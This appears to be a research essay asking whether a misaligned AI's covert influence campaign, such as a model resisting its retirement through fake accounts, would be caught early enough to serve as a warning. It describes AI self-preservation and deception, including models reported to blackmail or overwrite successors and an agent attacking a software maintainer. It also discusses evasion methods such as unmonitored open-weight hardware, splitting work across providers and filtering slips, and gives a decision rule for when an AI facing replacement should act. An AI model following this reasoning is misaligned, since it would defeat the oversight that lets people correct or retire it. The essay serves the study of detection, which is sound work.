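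The administration accused these programmes of censoring Americans. Intelligence officials called the centre redundant and said other offices would take over its main functions. The FBI told CNN that it still pursues foreign influence cases, but a former FBI official feared that if Russia interfered in an election again, "we won't know it until after the fact". Some of the work may be returning, as DiResta reports that a State Department contractor recently advertised for researchers to map networks of fake accounts.

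Much of the remaining public evidence comes from companies that investigate their own services. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the misuse of their models, and Google still publishes its bulletins. Meta has gone from monthly reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour to quarterly and then half-yearly threat reports. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers ask the largest platforms for internal data to study systemic risks. This could help them find operations that a platform has missed. However, approval covers only a specific research project, and a general search for unknown campaigns may be hard to describe in advance.

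The exposure rate may have fallen for operations that only outsiders would have noticed, because fewer people are looking. It may have risen for operations that use commercial AI models, because the AI companies now look for them. A list of exposed operations would mainly show the rise.

### Whether hidden operations reach anyone

One reply is that the missing operations don't matter much. An operation that reaches many people has many possible witnesses, so undetected operations may mostly be ones that nobody reads. Plenty of exposed operations failed to find an audience. DiResta describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections with 705,864 tweets, 84 percent of which received no likes. According to the Clemson researcher Darren Linvill, the 200 accounts that X announced in 2026 also had almost no audience.

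The Burke Institute's accounts on Meta's platforms had only a few hundred followers, but other operations built large followings before anyone exposed them. A network run from Israel had about 248,000 followers on Instagram when Meta removed it, though some of those may have been fake. Another, run from France and Spain and probably working for Russians, had about 184,000 followers on Facebook. Facebook pages and accounts run by allies of Brazil's president Jair Bolsonaro reached more than 2 million people before their removal in 2020. Like the Congress for Cultural Freedom and the Indian network, these cases suggest that a large following does not reliably lead to quick exposure.

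Follower counts are also a poor measure of influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) cautions that platforms' figures for reach and engagement do not directly show how an operation affected its audience.

If popular operations are the easiest to find, the hidden ones are probably even less popular than those on record, and the recorded failures are reassuring. But if investigators mostly catch operations that copy text or reuse accounts, the record overrepresents careless operators, and the hidden ones may be more skilful. Both effects probably exist, and the public record can't show which is stronger.

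## Adjusting for a campaign that an AI runs by itself

People ran all the known operations, and their habits exposed several of those operations. Operators pasted text from X into Facebook without editing it, posted during Chinese office hours and used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. An AI running a campaign by itself would not keep office hours and might have no superiors, but it would leave some traces that people do not. Premise 3 of the hopeful argument is that AI systems will be able to run campaigns before they can hide them, so it matters which traces are added and which are removed when an AI replaces the human operators.

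### Swarms and the detectors they weaken

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, use the term "malicious AI swarm" for a group of AI agents that could run such a campaign. Bostrom is one of the 22 authors. By their definition, the agents:

- keep lasting identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses
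- need very little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms.

The commercial service that Anthropic caught using Claude in 2025 came close, but a person had set it up and chosen its aims.

Agents can look less alike to a coordination detector by writing in different voices, using each community's slang and posting at irregular times. Lasting identities help too, because an account that has stayed in character for a year has an ordinary history and real followers, and doesn't show the abrupt change in behaviour that a bought account does. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to test huge numbers of small variations and keep whatever gets the best response. A swarm could use the same method to learn which posts get its accounts removed.

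Much of this is a forecast, and the tests on Telegram data suggest it is partly too pessimistic, because the similar-meaning detector still found every campaign that posted four times a day. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist who co-wrote the swarm paper, writes in an article that Stuff republished that even when agents look different from one another, their shared objective often produces patterns that are unlikely to arise naturally.

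### Experiments with agents that coordinate

Agents that help one another can also make one another easier to detect. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 50 AI agents on a simulated social network modelled on X. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 imitated real users from the 2020 US election, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. All 50 used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran each version three times.

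No human chose any of the campaign agents' actions. In one version, the agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they also met privately every five rounds to propose tactics, and a separate agent turned the proposals into a ranked list of five.

| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Also planned together | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
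| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in what agents reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

The agents coordinated almost as closely when they knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. Orlando and colleagues take this to mean that coordination can emerge without explicit guidelines. But in their appendix they describe the teammate version as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", so the agents may have had more help than the main text suggests.

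The campaign agents were easy to tell apart from the others. Even those that knew only their goal wrote far more like one another than ordinary agents did. Planning together brought in 59 percent more reposts from ordinary agents than having only a shared goal, but it also made the campaign agents more alike. In their meetings, several proposed that everyone use the same key phrases, a kind of repetition that detectors are built to find. However, the agents' task was to promote the hashtag, and the paper mentions no instruction to avoid detection, so it shows how agents coordinate when they have no reason to hide. The network was also so small that ten accounts made up a fifth of it.

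Another simulation raises the possibility that a campaign could end before anyone noticed it. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 80 AI agents argued against the majority view among 200 simulated Reddit users. After 50 rounds, the share of users against capitalism was 33.2 percentage points higher than without the agents, while the share against feminism was only 0.5 points higher. In the discussions of abortion, 20 agents had no detectable effect, and 80 agents that posted only every eighth round had little effect. When the 80 agents left after ten rounds, only about 1 point of their effect remained at the end, compared with 5.5 points when they left after 30 rounds.

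He and colleagues warn that agents that leave early would have "no traceable presence", but a real platform would still have their old posts and login records. Real people's new opinions also tend to fade within months, so a campaign aimed at a distant decision could not rely on persuading people early and then disappearing.

In the much larger IO Factory simulation, Olejnik and colleagues found that the AI operators reached about half of the simulated users but moved average trust in Russia by only 0.13 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and trust in public institutions by 0.34. In all three simulations, AI models played both the campaigners and the audience, and none tested whether agents could carry out a campaign while trying to hide.

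### A coding agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a person, apparently without being told to. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act by itself on a computer and online. Its operator had told it to find and fix bugs in free scientific software. It proposed a small improvement to Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, and a maintainer named Scott Shambaugh rejected the change. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog.

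The agent posted a link to the attack under its rejected code, so nobody had to search for it. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account's profile had a suspicious row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a common theme among OpenClaw agents. Shambaugh already knew the author was an AI and began drafting a reply the same day.

Finding the person responsible was much harder. The Shamblog appealed for the operator to come forward, and readers helped Shambaugh reconstruct the agent's activity. The agent had published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work without a long break. That stretch suggested that no human was doing the work, but it didn't identify the operator, who came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. As with the Zurich experiment, attribution depended on a confession, though this one was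 incomplete.

The operator claimed to have sent the agent only replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and not to have seen the post before it appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down" and called it a "scientific programming God". The instructions also invited the agent to edit them, so it is unclear who wrote some of the lines.

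The operator's story may be unreliable. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and notes that humans were behind much of the supposed AI activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The Shamblog cites an early estimate that humans pretending to be bots produced 54 percent of that activity.

If Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, the case supports one part of the hopeful argument, because an agent harmed someone who stood in its way and did it so clumsily that everyone could see. But it was a single attack rather than an influence campaign, and the agent made no attempt to hide. How quickly people noticed it is therefore weak evidence of how quickly they would notice the old model's 300 fake customers.

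### What a model's provider can see

The most valuable new trace is the record of what an AI model was asked to do and how it responded. An AI company sees only the parts of a human-run campaign that people bring to its model, but when an AI runs the campaign, every decision passes through a model, so the provider's logs could contain the whole plan. In IO Factory, the AI manager had no public account and sent its guidance to the operators privately, so a social media platform would never have seen that guidance, but the provider of a commercial model could have.

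An AI also needs written records. MJ Rathbun started each session without memory of the last one and relied on files that described its identity. An AI with 300 false identities would have to store what each one had said, where it claimed to work and whom it had befriended. Anyone who found these records could expose the entire campaign.

Copies of one model also write in a similar style and tend to react alike to the same news, as the AI-written channels in the simulated Telegram did. These similarities are in the posts themselves, so they remain wherever the model runs. They become less useful for detection as more genuine users let the same model write their posts.

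Computing bills are a weaker trace, because a campaign needs little computing power. Orlando and colleagues needed about an hour on two data-centre chips to run one round for all 50 agents. At that speed, 300 accounts taking one action a day each would need about six hours of computing a day. A large company could easily overlook that among its ordinary costs, although someone would still have to pay for it.

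There would be no provider logs if the AI used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on hardware that nobody monitors. Nobody outside could read the instructions, filter the answers or close the account. This is already practical. Olejnik ran the main IO Factory experiments on Gemma 4 31B and also got the system to work with several other open-weight models.

An operator can also keep using commercial models but divide the work among several companies. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between different companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Each company then has fewer conversations in which to spot a pattern of misuse.

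| Trace | People run the campaign | AI runs it through a commercial provider | AI runs it on unmonitored hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who know the secret | Often many | Few or none | Few or none |
| Wages, office hours, reports to superiors | Yes | Mostly gone | Mostly gone |
| Plans in a provider's logs | Only if staff use AI | Yes | No |
| Computing bills | Small | With the provider | With whoever supplies the hardware or power |
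| Files on each false identity | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, but only on that hardware |
| Shared habits of one model | Only if AI writes the posts | Yes | Yes |
| Posts, logins, payments for accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The old model runs on its company's computers, so to move the campaign to unmonitored hardware, it would have to copy itself there or hand the campaign to an open-weight model. Copying itself is the kind of single act that had a 20 percent chance of discovery in the earlier example. Handing over the campaign might be easier to conceal, but the less capable open-weight model would probably make more mistakes.

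### Fewer people who could talk

An AI can run a campaign without human accomplices, who might confess or change sides. Grimes's model gives a rough estimate of how much that reduces the risk. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of leaking it in any year, the chance of a leak within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

For small groups this is close to 1 − e^(−pNt), so halving the number of people roughly halves the risk. Grimes estimated p from three scandals:

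| Scandal | People counted | Years hidden | Estimated minimum chance of a leak, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest leak rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years, or 1,257 people for ten, with a 5 percent risk of a leak. A six-month campaign with a staff of 100 would have a 0.02 percent risk at that rate and a 1.2 percent risk at the FBI rate. If these rates are anywhere near right, replacing all 100 people with an AI would make exposure only slightly less likely.

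Grimes's rates may be wrong. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only exposed conspiracies, which probably makes the rates too high, and that the three cases have little in common. But Grimes also counted whole workforces as conspirators, which makes the rates too low. If only 300 of the 30,000 people at the National Security Agency knew about PRISM, the rate per person would be 100 times higher, and the six-month campaign would have a 2 percent risk of exposure. A critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called Grimes's input figures "completely unsupportable". Grimes intended them as conservative limits, and they are best treated that way here.

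Another objection matters more for an AI-run campaign. The philosopher M Dentith, whose critique Hagen develops, points out that none of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst reported misconduct by others at the FBI laboratory, and Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee experiment through his job at the US Public Health Service. Hagen replies that Grimes could still call them insiders, because they worked for those institutions.

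An AI can run a campaign without conspirators, but some people would still be in Whitehurst's position. An engineer at the AI company might see strange activity in a log, or a clerk at a payment firm might wonder why one customer is buying hundreds of old social media accounts. In the main cases, every known lead except the Zurich researchers' confession came from outsiders who noticed something, which suggests that conspirators were never the main danger to a campaign.

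### How reliable the AI would have to be

Some AI-run accounts have revealed that they were automated. In mid-2023, Menczer's team found a network of more than 1,000 accounts on X that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. The team named it "fox8" after a fake news site it advertised. The accounts held realistic conversations with one another and with people, and the team's own tool for recognising automated accounts could not tell them from humans. But they occasionally posted refusals, such as an apology that a request broke OpenAI's content policy. According to the article in Stuff, the programmers had carelessly failed to filter these out.

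The risk of such a slip adds up the same way as the weekly risk of exposure. If each action has a chance s of revealing the AI, the chance of getting through n actions without a slip is (1 − s)ⁿ. Over 2,000 actions, cutting the slip rate tenfold, from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent, raises the chance of no slips from 13.5 percent to 82 percent.

With 300 accounts each posting once a day, the old model would make 2,000 posts within a week and 54,600 in six months.

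| Chance of a slip per action | No slips in 2,000 actions | No slips in 54,600 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13.5% | Almost zero |
| 0.01% | 82% | 0.4% |
| 0.001% | 98% | 58% |
| 0.0001% | 99.8% | 95% |

An AI reliable enough for a week's work could still be almost certain to make a mistake over six months, which is one of the better reasons to expect a long campaign to fail. The AI could reduce that risk by posting less, but then it would persuade fewer people.

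A slip exposes the campaign only if somebody notices it and follows it up. If that happens to one slip in 50, an AI with a 0.01 percent slip rate has a 90 percent chance of getting through all 54,600 posts unexposed. The AI could also have a second copy check each post. If the checker caught nine slips in ten, only a tenth as many would be published, even without a better model. Menczer thinks fox8 was "only the tip of the iceberg" because more careful programmers can filter out posts containing slips or use open-weight models that don't refuse.

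The calculation assumes that slips are independent, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake in the same situation. Suppose slips come in bursts of 20. At an average rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of no slips in 2,000 actions rises from 13.5 percent to about 90 percent, because the same number of slips falls into far fewer incidents. But a burst would be easy to notice, since 20 customers would make the same strange remark, although a checker based on the same model might still miss it.

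Nobody has measured the slip rate of an AI running a campaign, so it is unclear which row of the table describes today's models. Researchers could start with a simulation such as IO Factory, which records every action, and count the posts that expose an operator.

The faster models become more reliable, the less time there is to catch a clumsy attempt. If developers took two years to cut the slip rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, a six-month campaign would have to begin in the first 18 months to finish before the more reliable models arrived. If they took one year, it would have to begin in the first six months. Investigators would also have better AI, but less time to use it.

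### Defences that would add traces

Schroeder and colleagues want to make campaigns more expensive to run and more likely to be discovered, though they don't expect to stop every swarm. They propose that platforms monitor traffic continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination and let outsiders audit the results. Researchers would test the detectors against simulated swarms, since they cannot observe how a real one makes decisions. Users could choose an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. A network of universities, charities and international bodies would share evidence across platforms.

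Swarms can learn to imitate genuine grassroots movements, so they might keep ahead of better monitoring. Proof that a human is behind an account would be harder to fake. Platforms could verify people without publishing their names and repeat the check periodically. The old model would then have to steal, buy or borrow 300 people's credentials. Each of those people could later become a witness, which would restore some of the risk that the campaign avoids by not involving people.

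Such identity checks would shut out the millions of people online who have no identity documents, and a leaked database of verified users could endanger dissidents. Criminals can also hijack verified accounts, and the checks would not stop an AI that hired real people, as the operators of Dark Clark did.

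## Judging whether a misaligned AI would start too early

An AI's mistakes during a long campaign can expose it only if it starts one. Premise 4 of the hopeful argument is that some misaligned system will start a campaign before it can hide well, but a system that understood its own weaknesses might wait.

### The debate about whether AI systems would wait

Researchers have debated this since 2020 in the comments on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger expected advanced AI systems at any given time to be very similar. Because training a system costs far more than running it, most organisations would use copies of an existing one, and the few that trained their own would use methods that had already worked. Developers would also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which could pass on hidden flaws.

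So if the first advanced system was deceiving its developers, most of the others probably would be too. Hubinger thought that systems this similar could easily coordinate, wait for the best moment and turn against people all at once, so there would be no isolated early failure to learn from.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a warning could come in several ways. A misaligned AI might bungle its plan, or try a plan it knew was unlikely to work because its developers were about to replace it. A person or another AI might expose it. Shah thought similarity between AI systems reduced only the chance that one would expose another. There would be no warning only if AI systems jumped from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a successful treacherous turn, and Shah saw no good reason to expect that.

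Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *Persuasion Tools*, answered that Hubinger's argument did not depend on a sudden jump in ability. He distinguished an AI's skill at taking power from its skill at deceiving people and its skill at judging whether it would succeed. All three might improve gradually. But if AI systems learn to deceive people and judge their chances before they learn to take power, they will wait until they are likely to win, and their first attempt will probably succeed.

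Shah objected that the same reasoning, applied to people, would imply that nobody deceives anyone until they can take over the world. People often deceive one another, and everyone knows this because some of them get caught. Kokotajlo responded with the example of a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The sailors keep quiet until enough of them have joined, so the captain may get no warning even though their strength grows gradually. Shah accepted that an AI might take over the world without any earlier AI having tried and failed, but still expected lesser deceptions to come to light first.

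An influence campaign is more like ordinary fraud than mutiny, because a small one can be useful by itself. The old model can benefit from a few more months in use without taking over the company. Kokotajlo replied to this kind of example that a company would shut down an AI it caught deceiving people, so the AI would need some way to escape punishment. One possibility Kokotajlo found "somewhat plausible" was an AI that tricks a chief executive into giving it money, then spends the money lobbying for legal rights so that the company can no longer switch it off. The old model's campaign has much the same purpose.

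The comparison with people has a weakness, though. Billions of people decide for themselves whether to risk a lie, so there is always somebody reckless enough to try. There are far fewer AI models, and thousands of copies of one model may all reach the same decision. Shah expected AI systems to differ more than people do, because developers train them for very different tasks. Another commenter compared them to Second World War fighter planes, which had many small differences but the same basic design. If AI systems are that similar, the human record is a poor guide to how often one will act rashly.

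### Weak and strong warning shots

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning. Kokotajlo called an AI's failed attempt to take over the world a "strong" warning shot, and something less serious a "weak" one. Shah would count problems that developers found in the laboratory. Hubinger counted only obvious harm from a system already in use, such as harm from a model that acted against its developers' wishes while trying to avoid detection. The old model's campaign would meet Hubinger's definition if it did enough visible harm.

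Shah estimated the chance of several kinds of warning, assuming that AI systems able to cause each kind of harm are already doing a significant amount of work, that nobody has solved the alignment problem in practice, and that abilities improve without sudden jumps.

| Kind of warning | One of Shah's examples | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to trust | An assistant pretends that it can't use a scheduling tool | 95% |
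| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI blows up a building after hiding its plan from everyone | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

These are one person's guesses. Shah gave the 20 percent figure mainly because a failed takeover seemed unlikely but hard to rule out. An AI's secret campaign to stay in use would probably belong in one of the first two rows. Kokotajlo also expected various weak warnings, but thought they would make institutions only moderately more careful. Premise 4 is therefore fairly easy to defend if a weak warning is enough, but much harder if it requires a failed takeover.

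### When acting early makes sense

Hubinger described one situation in which a deceptive AI might act too soon. The AI isn't sure it has enough power to succeed, but it may lose its chance if it waits, because another AI could act first, or its developers could change its aims through retraining or replace it with a system that has different values.

A simple rule shows how strong this pressure has to be. Let p(now) be the AI's chance of success if it acts today, p(later) its chance if it survives until it is more capable, and r the chance that its developers replace it before then. Acting now pays if

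p(now) > (1 − r) × p(later)

Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of success now and would have a 60 percent chance later. If r is 90 percent, waiting gives it a 0.1 × 60 = 6 percent chance, so it acts now. If r is 70 percent, waiting gives it an 18 percent chance, so it waits. The two options are equally good for the AI when r is about 83 percent.

By this rule, a rash attempt makes sense for an AI with so much to gain from waiting only if it is very likely to lose its place. The old model is in that position because the company has already decided to replace it. Once the replacement is complete, the old model's chance of success falls to almost nothing. If it cares only about staying in use, even a poor campaign is better than none.

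The rule leaves out what happens after a replacement. Hubinger argued that a deceptive AI might lose little by being replaced, because its successor would probably have similar goals. If there is a 10 percent chance that the successor shares the AI's goals, and such a successor also has a 60 percent chance of success, then at r = 90 percent waiting is worth 6 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 60 = 11.4 percent, and the AI should wait. Shah doubted that misaligned systems would share the same goals merely because developers had built them in similar ways. This disagreement matters because, in this example, the AI should wait if the chance that its successor shares its goals is above about 7 percent.

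The rule also assumes the AI gets no second attempt after a failure, which fits an armed takeover better than a persuasion campaign. If a persuasion campaign fails without anyone noticing, the AI can try again later. At a 2 percent weekly risk of detection, a six-month campaign has a 59 percent chance of staying hidden. In the example with r = 70 percent, acting now then gives the AI a total chance of success of 10 + 0.9 × 0.59 × 18, or about 19.6 percent, compared with 18 percent from waiting. An AI might therefore start a persuasion campaign early even though it would wait before trying anything more drastic.

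An exposed AI could also end up worse off than one that retired quietly, because a company might archive a retired model but delete one that had deceived it. In the comments on *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a reader suggested that companies should promise to preserve old models, mainly to reassure people who had become attached to them. Such a promise might also give the model a reason not to risk exposure, provided it believed the promise and valued being stored even if it was no longer used.

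*If Anyone Builds It*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a variant of OpenAI's o1 model that, in testing, lied and tried to overwrite its successor's weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). It also describes models that attempted blackmail to avoid modification. These models acted with no realistic prospect of winning, which is evidence against the idea that AI systems learn to judge their chances before acting. The evidence is limited, because the behaviour appeared only some of the time, in artificial situations, and the models may have been playing a role.

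### Choosing persuasion because each step looks harmless

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, by the pseudonymous writer KAP, gives another reason to expect an attempt. KAP imagines an AI that understands people very well but can run at full strength only in a large data centre, where people could shut it down. It would lose everything if it tried to seize physical infrastructure and failed. Because it refuses to take even a small risk of early detection, it tries instead to make shutting it down unpopular.

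The campaign begins with the people who are easiest to win over. KAP's revised version puts them at perhaps 25 to 30 percent of the public, based on a general impression of history rather than a measurement. To widen its support, the AI then offers a cause to fanatics, practical benefits to the middle class and personal advantage to the powerful. Each gain in support makes people a little more willing to relax the limits on the AI, which makes the next gain easier. No single step looks like an attack. The AI's owners may also tolerate the campaign because devoted users are profitable.

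KAP is "very uncertain" about all this and raises several objections:

- The scenario needs a long period in which AI can shift public opinion but can't safely seize infrastructure or rapidly make itself more capable.
- It relies on one AI, or one coordinated group, being well ahead of the rest. If many organisations can build an AI capable of a faster takeover, one of those AIs will probably try that first. In an earlier version of the essay, KAP scored the world only 2 out of 10 on this condition.
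- Building a movement might be as risky as seizing infrastructure, in which case a cautious AI would avoid both.
- People who recognise the manipulation might stop it at the beginning.

KAP answers the objection about risk by arguing that people watch for open threats more than for changes in opinion, and that some low-risk action must be able to shift beliefs slightly. A single action probably can be low-risk. But a movement needs many of them, and 100 steps with a 0.5 percent chance of exposure each carry a total risk of 39 percent. An AI that refused to take even small risks would find that unacceptable.

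KAP's case is stronger if exposure of an influence campaign would harm the AI less than exposure of a direct attack. A company that discovers an attempt to seize a power station will switch the AI off immediately, but if it discovers some suspicious fan accounts, it may only delete them. KAP also argues that the people best placed to stop the AI may not want to, because they profit from it or agree with its movement. The AI could then accept a higher risk of exposure than it would for a direct attack.

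This partly supports premise 4, since an AI too weak to seize power would have a reason to start persuading people now. But the hopeful argument depends on an AI that campaigns early and clumsily, and KAP's AI is patient and careful. It would choose persuasion because it expected people not to notice. The AI may also have too little time to be patient. If rival companies are only months apart, an AI that spends years building a movement could lose its lead before the movement is useful.

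### Why a warning would come from a weaker system

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt that gave people time to respond. In their words, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Any disaster that served as a warning would therefore almost certainly come from a much less capable AI.

They also doubt that danger will increase in visible steps. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. So AI systems still too weak to be a serious threat might never do anything unmistakably alarming.

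None of this contradicts premise 4, which requires only that a weaker system try something. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "maybe" when asked whether there will be warning shots. Their argument narrows the range of systems that could provide one. The system must be capable enough to do something alarming but not capable enough to avoid exposure or to win. That range could be very small for an armed takeover. It should be wider for influence campaigns, because running a few hundred fake accounts takes much less ability than defeating a government, and an AI could be good at writing posts long before it was good at disguising payments.

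### How better detection can produce fewer warnings

The chance of a warning is the chance that an AI attempts a campaign multiplied by the chance that someone then exposes it. A higher chance of exposure tends to lower the chance of an attempt, because an AI that expects to fail has less reason to try. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Chance of an attempt | Chance of exposure if attempted | Chance of a warning | Chance of a campaign that stays hidden |
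|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |

Warnings are most likely in the middle row, where detection is mediocre. With excellent detection, a warning is hardly more likely than with poor detection, but people are far safer because there are few hidden campaigns. Someone who wants to prevent campaigns should therefore prefer the bottom row, even though it produces much less evidence to show politicians or the public than the middle row does.

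A lack of warnings is therefore hard to interpret, because it looks the same to the public whether detection is poor or excellent. If no campaign has come to light and detection is poor (top row), there is a 78 percent chance (72 out of 92) that one is running or has already run unseen. If detection is excellent (bottom row), the chance is about 1 percent.

Deterrence can also postpone an attempt rather than prevent it. One commenter on Manheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay that appeals to AI systems not to help build more capable ones, considers companies that watch their models closely but gradually lose the ability to stop them. In that scenario, better oversight means that an AI takes longer to get past the companies and is more capable when it does. A strategic AI will wait even longer. The bottom row is then safe only while detection keeps pace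 with the AI systems it is meant to deter.

An AI is deterred by the chance of exposure it expects, which may differ from the real one. If a company kept its monitoring methods secret, an AI might believe its chance of exposure was 10 percent when it was really 90 percent. With an 80 percent chance of an attempt, the chance of a warning would then be 72 percent. Secrecy would produce more warnings than openness but less deterrence, and it would raise the chance of a hidden campaign from 1 percent to 8 percent.

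A model due to be retired also has little to lose by making an early attempt, so a high risk of exposure might not deter it. Companies that want to catch such an attempt therefore have good reason to watch a model most closely between announcing its retirement and switching it off.

### Systems that misjudge their chances

An AI with no deadline will usually fail early only if it wrongly expects to succeed. That mistake is easy to make, because the AI would have to predict how moderators, journalists and customers will react, and know what records the platforms keep and how reliable it is itself. If the old model underestimated its own slip rate by a factor of ten, it might expect a 58 percent chance of getting through six months without a slip when the real chance was 0.4 percent.

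If many misaligned systems judge their chances independently, at least one will probably start too early, even if such mistakes are rare. Suppose one system in 100 is overconfident enough to start a campaign it should have postponed. With ten systems, the chance that at least one starts too early is about 10 percent. With 100 it is 63 percent, and with 300 it is 95 percent. The first AI to act is likely to have badly overestimated its chances, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

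Those percentages assume that the systems make their mistakes independently, so Hubinger's argument about similarity applies here too. If all 300 are copies of one model with the same information, they will tend to be overconfident or cautious together, and the chance of an early attempt could be close to 1 percent rather than 95. The chance depends on how many misaligned systems differ in how they judge risk, and nobody knows how many there will be. Developers would increase that number by training models for different tasks with different methods, and by releasing new versions often, since each version is another chance for a misaligned system to misjudge its position.

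## Judging whether an exposed campaign would work as a warning

Premise 5 of the hopeful argument is that if a misaligned system starts too early and investigators expose its campaign, people will see the campaign as a danger from AI and act. This is hard to test because people disagree about what a warning looks like. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". No disaster has happened yet, so one person sees a narrow escape and another sees a minor bug that engineers can fix.

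The essay's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some of its users. People knew the chatbot couldn't carry out its threats, so they laughed at them, set them to music and got used to them. Failed attempts at manipulation may look just as silly. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, because the clumsiest campaigns are the easiest both to catch and to laugh off. If the old model's fake customers all praised it in the same odd phrase, the story might spread mainly as a joke.

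### Eight criteria

People can avoid some of this disagreement by choosing criteria before anything happens. Writers who want to halt the development of superhuman AI proposed eight criteria in August 2026. They assessed pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure, but not influence campaigns, so the table's verdicts on a campaign like the old model's are a separate judgement.

| Criterion | What it requires | Verdict | Reason |
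|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a real chance of happening | Uncertain | A system has to start too early and get caught |
| Timely | People can still prevent something worse | Uncertain | A weak system's campaign would come early, but exposure can take years |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Fail | Nobody is hurt, and much of the evidence is lists of accounts |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Uncertain | The campaign is slow, but its exposure could be one day's big story |
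| Unexpected | It changes what people thought possible | Uncertain | Fake accounts surprise nobody, but an AI with its own aims might |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Probably fail | Investigators will suspect people first |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Uncertain | People may blame a government or a platform instead |
| Response available | Someone has a suitable policy ready | Uncertain | Deleting the accounts is easy and may pass for a full response |

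Disruption to ordinary life seems to impress people more than technical skill does. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, and drivers queued for petrol during the resulting shortages. In 2015, hackers carried out a more sophisticated attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but the power came back within hours and the attack made little lasting impression outside the security field. An influence campaign might not disrupt daily life at all, so its exposure might make little impression on the public.

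Some sceptics might not change their minds even after serious harm. In a forecasting study involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent. They said a series of worsening incidents, ending in 100,000 deaths or over $10 billion in damage, would raise their estimate only to 0.25 percent. But people can support stricter rules without expecting extinction, so exposing a campaign might change policy without changing those estimates much.

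Attribution matters most, because surprise and backlash both depend on it. Platforms have exposed hundreds of human-run networks, and the announcements have become routine. If investigators blamed people for the old model's campaign, its exposure would probably seem routine too.

### Establishing whose aims a campaign serves

Investigators look for a human sponsor because every operation they have traced so far had people behind it. The old model's posts would fit that assumption, since a government, a contractor, a rival company or the model itself could produce the same praise from the same fake customers. Even if investigators proved that an AI wrote every word, they would still not know who had asked for it.

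| Evidence | If the campaign serves people's aims | If it serves the AI's own aims |
|---|---|---|
| Model logs | Someone asks for the campaign | The model plans it unasked, perhaps during other work |
| Payments | The money leads to a client or employer | The money leads to funds that the model controls |
| Search for a sponsor | Someone gained and was in contact with the operators | A thorough search finds nobody |
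| Controlled tests | The model campaigns only when told to | The model campaigns again when it faces retirement, without being told to |

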